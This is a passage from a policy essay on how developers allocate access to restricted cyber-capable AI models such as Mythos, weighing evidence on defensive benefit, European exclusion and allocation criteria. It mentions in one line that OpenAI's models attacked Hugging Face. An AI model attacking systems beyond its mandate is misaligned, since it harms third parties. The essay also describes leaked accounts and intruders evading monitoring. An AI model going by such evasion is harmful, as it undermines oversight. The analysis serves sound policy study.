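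A model that a hospital can't use may still endanger it. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through private channels soon after its launch. Other developers soon built models with similar abilities. Every patch that a Glasswing partner ships gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes, which puts anyone who installs the patch late at risk. Attackers who find large companies harder to break into may also turn to small ones.

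In the spring these dangers were mostly forecasts. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* noted that nobody had publicly shown Mythos being used to attack a European institution. A developer is less responsible when the attacker uses someone else's model. The danger from patches is the easiest to trace to Anthropic, because its own programme led to the patches.

### Thirteen firms with the model

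The best evidence on the second premise comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026), a study of what early access did for the firms that had it. Mosk counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public between October 2025 and September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. He compared 13 firms with access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, barely changed the results, because they had only ten public flaws between them over the 12 months.

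A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, since other things changed in 2026 too. Mosk used a method called difference-in-differences. If a Glasswing firm's disclosures triple while a Chinese firm's rise by half, the method credits access with a doubling, because 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. His equation is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

where N is the number of a firm's flaws that became public in a month. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect absorbs whatever affected every firm at once. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, access raised disclosures by about 119%, or 36 extra flaws a month for a firm that had averaged 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that can do the most damage, rose by about 150%.

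The firms seem to have found new flaws with the model. Their staff found about 4 of the published flaws per firm each month before the launch and 32 afterwards. The typical flaw became public 22 days after someone reserved an identifier for it, down from 75, which suggests that the firms were not just clearing a backlog. They fixed flaws reported by outsiders about as quickly as before.

The size of the benefit depends on the comparison group. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, including Oracle, Adobe and Germany's SAP. He had to end that comparison in May because some of the 26 may have joined the programme when Anthropic expanded it in June.

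| Outcome for Glasswing firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | Up about 119% | Up about 40% |
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Number of flaws exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No detectable change |

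The 40% figure is probably the better guide for a European software company. Like the 26 firms, such a company could buy American developers' public models all along, whereas the Chinese firms had to rely on weaker domestic ones. But 40% is a shaky estimate that covers only the first two months after the launch, and the gap with the Chinese firms widened later. Part of that gap came from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to the public in February. When Mosk accounted for that model separately, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 119% to about 63%.

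Anthropic chose large American companies, not a random sample, and a small supplier of hospital software with no security team might benefit much less from the same model. Mosk checked for other explanations where he could. The two groups had not been diverging before Glasswing firms got the model, he found no effect when he pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, and leaving out any one firm changed the result little. Chinese disclosures also rose slightly after the launch, so a clampdown by Beijing on publishing flaws probably doesn't explain the gap.

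Published flaws are only part of what the model found. The study implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 firms, while Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mosk also could not see whether anyone installed the patches. He measured how fast companies wrote fixes, so his results are weak evidence about the security of a hospital that installs them late.

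### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

The share of flaws that attackers exploited could have fallen just because the firms published more flaws. Suppose the firms publish 380 flaws in a month and attackers exploit five of them, or 1.3%. If the firms then publish 850 and attackers exploit the same number, the share drops to 0.6%, although nobody is any safer from those five. Mosk similarly found that attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly published Glasswing flaws within three months, both before and after the launch. His figures rule out a doubling of that number, but not a moderate rise or fall.

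It is reassuring that Mosk found no sign, in the first few months, that publishing many more flaws had given attackers many more ways in. But the number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with the 26 large firms. People who install patches slowly now run software with more known weaknesses and more ready-made tools for attacking them. Attackers had not yet made much use of this, perhaps because they can exploit only a limited number of flaws at once.

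The study can't settle whether attackers turned to the excluded firms. The main comparison includes only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months of publication, too few to show a trend. For exploited flaws in Chinese products, the first public evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after publication, while for Glasswing firms it typically appears on the day of publication. Attacks from the summer of 2026 may therefore not show up until 2027. Mosk's sources also list which flaws attackers used but don't count the victims, so a flaw that let criminals into one bank would count the same as one that let them into 5,000 clinics.

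The study shows that protection became more unequal between software makers, which affects their customers wherever they live. Most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products were in devices such as routers and cameras, which attackers take over in large numbers and use together. The owner of a cheap Chinese router had no part in Anthropic's dispute with China, but the router's maker could not use Mythos Preview to find its flaws.

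### The risk of one more user

The third premise is plausible for almost any single applicant. A careful bank would use the model under Anthropic's monitoring, and if Anthropic already admits 200 organisations, one more adds very little risk.

But thousands of defenders could make the same argument, and a developer that accepts it from one has to accept it from all of them. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%, with 200 independent organisations, and 86% with 2,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer can refuse an applicant who is no more dangerous than the ones it admitted.

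A leaked account does less damage than stolen weights because the developer can close it. The developer can also give new users tighter limits. The sum shows that places are scarce, so the developer has to justify how it shares them out. An applicant who is no riskier than an admitted firm, and needs the model more, has a legitimate complaint even if the programme cannot safely expand.

The conclusion also allows for giving defenders "something as good" as the model. A hospital wants the flaws in its systems found and fixed, and has little reason to care whether its own staff operate the model. If a trusted contractor does the work equally well, the hospital has no further claim on grounds of safety. The hospital's claim to the model itself is strongest when nobody else can examine its systems.

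### Europe without Mythos

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, so no European bank was included. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, told a conference in Rome that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Later that month his colleague Michael Theurer, who supervises banks, urged European governments and the European Commission to officially request access. Theurer told Canepa, in *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, that banks understood the threat but, without the model, could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying".

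The White House also had a say in who could use the model. Anthropic had proposed admitting about 70 more organisations, but the White House had spent weeks blocking the plan. According to The Next Web, it refused because the model could be misused and because the secure facilities and monitoring for a larger group did not yet exist. The US National Security Agency was already using the model. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem in Brussels on 4 May but did not secure access.

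The European Commission also had no access to Anthropic's model as of 11 May, despite four or five meetings with the company, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission's AI Office and to European governments and businesses. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer was generous, and it also helped OpenAI win customers from a rival.

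Whether OpenAI's model was as good is disputed. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* argued from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as they could with Mythos. Mosk cites two other tests in which Mythos Preview did clearly better. It scored 57.2 to GPT-5.5's 40.7 on a US government test of exploit-building, and in the other test it built working exploits for 157 of 898 real flaws, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5. Europe seems to have been offered a useful substitute with roughly three quarters of the capability, at least for building exploits.

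The European Central Bank (ECB) told banks not to wait for either model. Frank Elderson, a senior ECB official, said that lacking access made it even more important to act quickly, according to Statement's *AI Is Reshaping Cyber Threats, ECB Warns Banks to Act* (2026). In July the ECB wrote to the heads of the largest euro-area banks and gave them until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with such models (Linklaters, *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, 2026). EU law made the banks responsible for managing the risk but, as ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) points out, gave them no right to the tool.

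After meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU first had to set up a secure way of using it. The two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems while officials used the model, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. When Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, some of the new participants were in EU countries.

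Ten days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some early partners, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA had no access. Constantin (2026) observed in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the export rule, "not merit", determined who kept the model. The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but at first Mythos 5 was available again only to approved American organisations (Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*).

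ENISA finally had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, but only for defensive use and without the newer version 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the agency received within about a week of its release. By then, 30 members of the European Parliament had written to demand access for ENISA, and the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers in August. The Commission has not said whether any of this pressure was why ENISA got access to Mythos 5.

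### Safety, business and a say

Nagel and Theurer worked for the same central bank and wanted the same model, but gave different reasons. European politicians gave a third. People often conflate these complaints, although an answer to one may not address the others.

| Complaint | Who made it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal safety | Theurer: banks can't test which of their flaws the model would find | The model, an equally good one, or someone else finding and fixing the flaws |
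| Commercial advantage | Nagel: access for a few distorts competition | The same terms for competitors, or rules that stop partners using the model to win business |
| Lack of a say | Members of the European Parliament: Washington or a private company decides what Europe may use | A real part in the decision, even if the decision goes against them |

Suppose Anthropic had offered to search every European bank's software for free and help fix what it found. The banks would have been about as safe as JPMorganChase. A European security firm that competes with CrowdStrike would still have been at a disadvantage, and the EU would still have had no influence over who got the next model. Suppose instead that European officials had taken part in the original decision and agreed to keep the first group small. They could not have complained that nobody asked them, but the banks would have been just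 as exposed.

ENISA's access in September may improve safety if the agency's findings reach banks and hospitals, but it does not help a company that competes with a Glasswing partner. Two members of the European Parliament, Stéphanie Yon-Courtin and Sandro Gozi, had told Schaefer in May that Europe could not depend on decisions made in Washington or by private companies. Europe still depended on them in September, although the AI Office's new powers gave it more leverage.

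Unequal safety is the most serious of the three complaints, because a break-in at a bank or hospital hurts customers and patients who had no part in the dispute. The commercial complaint is usually weaker. Companies often give some partners better terms than others, and a security firm has no general right to its rivals' tools. The commercial complaint becomes stronger when a developer justifies its choice of partners by public safety, since the public then has reason to object if the arrangement mainly helps those partners sell products.

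Having no say matters even to people who are well protected now, because whoever controls access can take it away. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that the June order showed other countries that the United States could withhold American AI at will, and that some may turn to Chinese models instead. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Schneier and Lie had earlier objected on similar grounds to a private company deciding which critical systems to protect first.

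### Others left outside

Independent researchers find flaws in companies' software and often earn a bounty for each valid report. None of them received Mythos Preview, so they competed without it against the Glasswing firms' own staff to find the same flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, relative to each group's earlier reporting, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who had never worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other firms' code, and they were no more likely to stop working.

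The 57% fall was small in absolute terms for most of these researchers. Even those who did most of their work on Glasswing code had reported only about one flaw a year there, so they now report about one fewer every two years. Part of the fall may have continued a decline that began in 2025. Newcomers did well, and outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall. Mosk has no data on earnings, so some researchers may have lost more income than we would expect from the counts. Their complaint is mainly commercial, since nobody is less safe when a different person finds the flaw.

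Small banks have a better claim on grounds of safety. The banks that got access were usually the biggest, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that Japan's three largest banks were likely to get it next. Smaller banks buy much of their software from contractors, and the ECB warned that an attacker who finds a flaw in one contractor's product may be able to break into several banks. A small bank may therefore gain more if its supplier has the model than if the bank has it.

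Hospitals may have benefited in June, when the organisations that joined included some in healthcare and power, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic would not name the organisations, so a patient can't find out whether her hospital or its suppliers take part. Many hospitals also install patches late, as they did before WannaCry, which is a more basic problem for them than undiscovered flaws.

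Water utilities are often in a worse position. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that was reachable from the internet with a default password. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that over 70% of the water systems it had recently inspected violated basic security requirements. Mythos Preview would have been little use to utilities that still used default passwords. But the threat to them is growing, because a newer version of the model completed the UK institute's industrial simulation within weeks of the first version failing it.

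Poorer countries were almost entirely absent. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries with new participants, which came from an unnamed source. All are rich except India, and none are in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, though the list may be incomplete. Price would also have been a barrier once the free credits ran out.

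The Stimson Center observes that poorer countries are adopting open models, which are cheaper and easier to adapt to local needs. Within months, open models will give defenders there abilities comparable to those of the withheld model. But defenders who rely on open weights never get a head start, because every attacker gets the weights on the same day.

### If nobody had the model

A developer can reply that refusing everyone would protect no one. Project Glasswing left a Portuguese clinic without the model, but the clinic would also have gone without it if Anthropic had given it to no one. Philosophers, following Derek Parfit, call this the levelling-down objection. If inequality were all that mattered, we could improve things by making the lucky worse off, for instance by blinding everyone who can see, which seems absurd.

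The objection works against anyone who wants to close the programme for the sake of equality, but most excluded defenders want to join it. Theurer asked for European banks to be given access alongside the American ones, and he would have gained nothing if JPMorganChase had lost its access. A developer can't answer such a request by pointing out that it could have given access to no one.

The objection also assumes that protecting some people leaves the rest no worse off, which may be false. Take two groups of 1,000 organisations, and suppose criminals break into 50 in each group every year. The first group gets a model that halves its break-ins. What happens next depends on the 25 attacks that no longer succeed:

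| What the thwarted attackers do | Break-ins, protected group | Break-ins, excluded group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, nobody thwarted | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All give up | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Ten of the 25 succeed against the excluded group | 25 | 60 | 85 |
| All 25 succeed against the excluded group | 25 | 75 | 100 |

In the third row the programme is worth having, since it prevents 15 break-ins. But ten organisations in the excluded group have suffered break-ins that would otherwise have happened to someone else. They can complain that the programme harmed them, without appealing to equality. Under Hansson's rule, the developer would owe the excluded group some of the gains, perhaps as help with patching. In the last row the programme only moves harm from the organisations Anthropic chose to those it did not choose.

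Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Ransomware gangs often choose victims by how easy they are to break into, which suggests that some attackers would move on to easier targets, though a spy who wants a particular ministry's files probably would not. Since neither Mosk's data nor any other public figures measure this, a developer shouldn't assume that its programme leaves outsiders no worse off.

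### Patches that reach everyone

Most excluded defenders use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else. When Google uses Mythos Preview to fix a flaw in Chrome, the clinic in Portugal gets the fix along with JPMorganChase, for free and without applying for access. A developer could argue that giving Google the model protects more hospitals than giving it to any one hospital would.

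The evidence supports much of this. The security teams at Debian, Ubuntu and other distributors, which package the Linux operating system for the public, did not have the model. Mosk found that they still typically shipped fixes for Glasswing flaws one day after publication, as they had before the launch. The researchers who moved to other firms' code spread the benefit further, though probably not by much. The 981 who had done most of their work on Glasswing code used to report a combined total of about 20 flaws a month in other non-Chinese firms' products. Multiplying that by two and a half adds about 30 flaws a month, shared among thousands of firms, compared with roughly 470 for the 13 firms with the model.

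This benefit doesn't extend to software that nobody with the model has examined. A hospital may depend on an appointment system that a local firm wrote 15 years ago, and a water utility on control programs that its own engineers adapted. A small country's tax office may use software that exists nowhere else. Google will never patch these systems, and independent researchers usually can't obtain the code. An attacker with a similar model could search them without competition. Such software used to have some protection because few skilled attackers would spend weeks on it, but with open-weight models of that kind, the search may now cost a few dollars.

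Shared patches weaken a clinic's claim to the model if the clinic uses only common products and installs updates promptly. They give much less protection to an organisation that relies on custom or local software, and such organisations tend to be smaller and poorer than those Anthropic first gave access to.

### Whether they could use it

Some excluded defenders could not have made good use of the model. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned in April that immediate, broad access could endanger Swiss banks, because too many findings at once might overwhelm the staff who handle security incidents. The ECB's vice-president, Luis de Guindos, concluded in May that euro-area banks were broadly not ready for such models and needed to spend more on defences and patch faster, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that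 the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity" as a tester, whereas the UK's institute had a proven record.

These are good reasons to admit some organisations later, or to give them a few findings at a time, but they don't show that those organisations need less protection. A bank that can't handle 500 reports still has the 500 flaws, and an attacker needs only one of them. The objection also doesn't apply to every applicant. Large European banks have sizeable security teams, and some European companies, including the bank BBVA and Deutsche Telekom, were using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-May.

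The objection that a defender is not ready can also become self-fulfilling. ENISA had no secure system for using Mythos when Anthropic made its offer, but it had little reason to build one for a model it could not get. The Commission now expects a secure testing platform to be ready by the end of 2026. An organisation can start preparing in April if it learns then what it would need to qualify. If it hears only that it is not ready, it will probably be no readier when the next model arrives.

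## How to choose who gets access, and what to offer the rest

Access to a restricted model is scarce because each new customer uses computing power, takes staff time to check, and gives attackers another account to steal. A developer that doesn't explain how it allocates access gives an advantage to applicants with good connections. Few rural water utilities could have spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, as some organisations did according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

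### Five criteria and four applicants

A developer can compare applicants by at least five criteria. Reach is the number of people an applicant's fixes would protect. Severity is how much harm a successful attack on the applicant would cause. Need depends on how weak the applicant's defences are and what other help it can get. Trustworthiness covers its intentions and its ability to keep the model away from other people. Nationality matters because an applicant must obey its own country's laws and governments may object to foreign users.

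Suppose an American developer has one place left and four applicants, three of them American. A browser maker has two billion users. A rural water utility serves 20,000 people and has no security staff. An unpaid maintainer looks after an open-source file-compression program used in thousands of other products. A foreign central bank runs the system through which its country's banks pay one another. In the table, 1 marks the strongest claim, though people could reasonably dispute some of the rankings.

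| Criterion | Browser maker | Water utility | Maintainer | Foreign central bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Severity | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Need | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Trustworthiness | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Nationality | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 1 (tied) | 4 |

The browser maker can protect two billion people with one update, but it already employs excellent security engineers and needs the model least. The utility needs help most, but it protects few people, and it still uses default passwords, so it could easily lose control of its account. An attack on the central bank could stop wages and pensions across a whole country. If we add up the ranks for the first four criteria, the bank and the browser maker tie for the best score. If we also include nationality, the bank drops to last place.

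Adding ranks is crude, because it hides how large the differences are. Reach, severity and need fit together better in a product:

benefit of access = people affected × harm to each × reduction in the chance of a successful attack

A developer can have good reason to give the largest firms access first, but be wrong to keep favouring them after they have fixed their easiest flaws. Suppose a successful attack through the browser would cost each user $5 on average, and a year's access would cut the chance of one by 1 percentage point. That access is worth 2 billion × $5 × 0.01, or $100 million. An attack on the utility would cost each resident $5,000, and good security work would cut the chance by 20 points, which is worth $20 million. With these invented numbers, the browser maker should go first. But once it has fixed the easiest flaws, another year might cut the chance by only 0.1 points,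 which is worth $10 million, so the next place should go to the utility.

The product has a moral weakness, because it lets very small losses to many people outweigh a disaster for a few. Hansson calls for an equitable system, which suggests reserving some help for people in grave danger, even when a larger group would gain more in total. The utility's 20 points also depend on somebody competent doing the work. If the utility has no security staff, it might get almost nothing from the model but a great deal from an engineer who knows how to use it.

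Trustworthiness works better as a minimum standard than as another factor to be multiplied with the rest, because no amount of reach would justify giving the model to a criminal. But it is hard to judge. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program with an unpaid maintainer. Over about two years this person gained control of its releases, and then added a backdoor into computers that ran it. An engineer discovered this by chance in March 2024. A long record of useful work had made Jia Tan look trustworthy, so developers need to check applicants' identities as well as their records.

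Developers use nationality partly as a substitute for judging trustworthiness. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including its legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to share access. Those dangers are real, but a developer can assess them directly without treating all foreigners alike. Anthropic also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, wherever they are. Software is used across borders, so refusing access to a foreign maintainer may leave American hospitals exposed. European banks were right to object if nationality was the only reason for refusing them.

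### The risk from each new account

In the earlier example about excluded defenders, each organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. In a less careful group, the chance might be 1%. The chance of at least one leak within a year among N independent organisations is then 1 − 0.99^N, which is 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200, roughly the sizes of Project Glasswing before and after it expanded in June. The expected number of leaks per year rises from 0.5 to 2.

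These figures count a leaked account the same whether an attacker uses it for an hour or for months. Monitoring can shorten the time he has, and tiered permissions limit what he can do in it, because most accounts don't unlock the most dangerous abilities. The table assumes that the developer takes 60 days to close a leaked account without good monitoring and three days with it. In the last row, only 20 of the 200 organisations have full permissions, and the figures count only leaked accounts with full permissions.

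| Programme | Chance of at least one leak | Expected leaks | Expected days of attacker use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 organisations, weak monitoring | 39% | 0.5 | 30 |
| 200 organisations, weak monitoring | 87% | 2 | 120 |
| 200 organisations, good monitoring | 87% | 2 | 6 |
| 200 organisations, good monitoring, 20 with full permissions | 18% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A well-monitored programme of 200 can therefore create less exposure than a poorly monitored one of 50. Three days is still long enough to do serious damage with a model that can attack a whole network in hours, and a careful intruder may look like a legitimate security tester. Monitoring also requires records, so Anthropic normally insists on keeping customers' data. However, it lets some organisations with an exemption use the programme without data retention, which makes any misuse by them harder to detect.

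Security requirements reduce each organisation's 1% chance of a leak. If they cut it to 0.25%, 200 organisations together have the same 39% chance of a leak that 50 had at 1%. But the applicants least able to meet strict requirements are often the ones that most need help.

The formula also assumes that leaks are independent. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, point out that a programme's security depends on the developer's systems and contractors as well as on each partner. A break-in at a contractor could expose many accounts at once. The developer might then have to suspend everyone, which it can do only while it hosts the model.

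### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed a way to decide how widely developers should share each capability. The strategy, called differential access, aims to widen the gap between what defenders can do and what attackers can do. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

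Developers should promote access to lower-risk capabilities, which might include sorting security alerts, by making them openly available and encouraging important defenders to adopt them. They should manage access to medium-risk capabilities, such as confirming that a suspected flaw is real, by controlling who gets the tool and giving some defenders priority. They should deny access by default to the highest-risk capabilities, perhaps including the ability to build complete attacks, and make exceptions only for selected defenders.

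Even at the strictest level, developers should put defenders first. Attackers will probably get a similar capability eventually, and defenders who have never seen it will not be ready. A developer that denies a capability to everyone outside the company therefore isn't following the IAPS framework, unless it uses the capability on defenders' behalf.

The framework is useful because it applies to capabilities rather than whole models, so it also fits a single model sold in two versions, like Fable and Mythos. But the rule that defenders come first doesn't determine which defenders get access when places are scarce. IAPS suggests considering a defender's role and maturity, meaning how well developed its security work already is. Mature defenders are more likely to use a model safely, but they aren't necessarily the ones who need protection, so a developer that relied too heavily on maturity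 would keep helping browser makers while delaying access for water utilities.

### Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries and in fields such as power, water, healthcare and hardware. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

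This test considers reach and severity but not need. The browser maker would pass easily, and the maintainer might, depending on which products contain the program. The rural utility would fail. So would many institutions that are very important to one country, because fewer than 20 countries have 100 million people. In the same announcement, Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The White House had objected to a smaller expansion that spring, so the size of the programme did not depend on Anthropic alone.

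OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and criticised small programmes two months later. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) rejects both unrestricted release and a small circle of chosen organisations. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Criminals already use existing models, and stronger capabilities will spread whatever one company does.
2. A country's security depends on many defenders, including local governments and small hospitals, so equipping only a few organisations is not enough.
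3. Unrestricted release would also equip attackers.
4. Developers should therefore give many verified defenders access quickly, with stricter checks for more powerful tools.

The second premise is only partly right. A small group of software makers already protects many of those defenders through ordinary updates, though these don't cover the defenders' custom software. The conclusion also assumes that OpenAI can verify thousands of users well enough to keep attackers out.

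OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria", and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Checking a passport is fairly objective, but OpenAI also considered how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security community, which someone has to judge. In September, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners the most advanced cyber abilities of its next model, Astra, as Fortune (2026) reported. This fits its principle that stronger tools need stricter vetting, but it also means OpenAI was choosing a small group to receive the strongest tools, despite its earlier objection to deciding centrally.

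Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered less capable models, to include Mythos, and moved existing Glasswing members into the highest of the programme's three tiers. Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, a larger OpenAI programme that has had two levels since August. By December, the two companies' programmes looked much more alike than they had in April.

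| | Anthropic: Glasswing, now the Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber, now part of Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in spring 2026 | Anthropic picked organisations whose software many people rely on | Applicants had to show their identity, intended use and likely defensive benefit |
| Numbers | Just over 50 organisations in April and about 200 in June | In April, OpenAI aimed for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams |
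| Levels in December 2026 | Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access | Blue for most defensive work, Red for specialised work such as simulated attacks |
| Identity checks | Registration details for organisations, photo ID and possibly a live selfie for individuals | Identity checks for all, with stronger verification for more permissive models |
| After a refusal | Applicants may try again after seven days | OpenAI's June guidance described no appeal |
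| Price | Users need a paid plan, and some also need usage credits for Mythos | Users pay commercial rates, with discounts or credits for some public bodies and small organisations |

Under the December edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the browser maker is already in the top tier if it belonged to Glasswing. The maintainer can apply as an individual for Defense Access, which covers analysing malicious software and confirming flaws, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The utility can apply for the same tier, but it must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December, it must use a kind that resists fake login pages, and an understaffed utility may struggle to set that up.

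The central bank could apply for any tier. Testing a payment system with the riskiest techniques would require Specialized Access, which allows up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier in depth with the US government and sets no target date for an answer. Existing Glasswing members do not need new approval for current models, so a bank that Anthropic left out in April must pass a review that JPMorganChase, a launch partner, can skip. The exemption saves work, but it also preserves the effects of a choice Anthropic made quickly and without an open application process.

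Neither company has described an independent appeal. Anthropic lets applicants send stronger evidence after a week, which helps if the first application lacked a document but is less useful to someone who thinks the criteria are unfair or the reviewer misjudged their application. A developer that controls access to important protection should at least give specific reasons for each refusal and have a different person review those that are disputed, though it might have to leave out details that would help impostors.

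Price can exclude people who pass every other test. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and they want defenders to have cheaper models that are good enough for routine work. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, giving priority to American water and power operators, along with local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Unlike Glasswing's 100-million-person estimate, this allocates access by need, but it also considers nationality first. Under an agreement that runs from October 2026 to December 2028, OpenAI approves every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue at half price, while the foreign central bank has no such entitlement.

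Free credits may still be hard to plan around. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest does not guarantee eligibility or funding, and it gives no timeline.

### Why access may not be enough

In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown. Both give people time to prepare, which they then have to use. China kept Covid-19 largely under control for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the best Western ones and too few elderly people took them. When it lifted its restrictions, a wave of deaths followed. Ee and Kraprayoon fear that defenders could waste a head start in the same way, and argue that avoiding this takes three kinds of work.

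A programme deciding whom to help first can start with security companies and cloud providers, because they have many customers, or with water, energy, transport and communications, because failures there would have serious consequences. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to also consider how long each service would take to recover. A power grid with good safety systems might be running again in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

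Translation means turning a model into a tool that a particular defender can use. A hospital, for example, can't let an experimental program restart its equipment during an operation, so developers and hospital staff could first test the tool on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the hospital's systems. UPGRADE, an American government research programme, is spending more than $40 million on tools of this kind for hospitals.

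Distribution means getting the finished tools to organisations and helping to install them. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do this quickly, because small utilities are scattered, have different systems and can't pay much. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly concludes that such organisations often lack money, urgency and technical expertise. Giving them free accounts would not be enough to solve any of these problems.

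The evidence is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. The firms that Mosk found to have benefited from Mythos Preview already had large security teams, and nobody has compared similar utilities with and without practical help. Waiting for a central programme to design defensive tools could also be slower, if Saxe, who argues for wide access, is right that the best tools will come from many people experimenting with strong models. The two approaches are compatible, because skilled volunteers can experiment with a model in ways that a hospital can't, and somebody can then adapt what they build for the hospital.

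### What a developer can offer instead

Defenders that don't get access to a model may still be able to have their code scanned by it. Since August, some of Anthropic's business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code through a product called Claude Security. SecurityWeek reported that these scans return a description of each flaw, a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer can't ask the model to write an exploit, and a person has to approve any fix. Someone who stole an account could learn about flaws in its owner's code, but could not freely use the model against everyone else.

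The scans cost the same as ordinary use of the model, according to TNW (2026), and cover only code that the customer owns. The browser maker and the maintainer would have such code, but the utility might have only a copy of a control program whose source code belongs to a supplier. A scan with a weaker model can also be useful. CyberScoop reported in June that customers had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an earlier version of Claude Security, which used a publicly available model.

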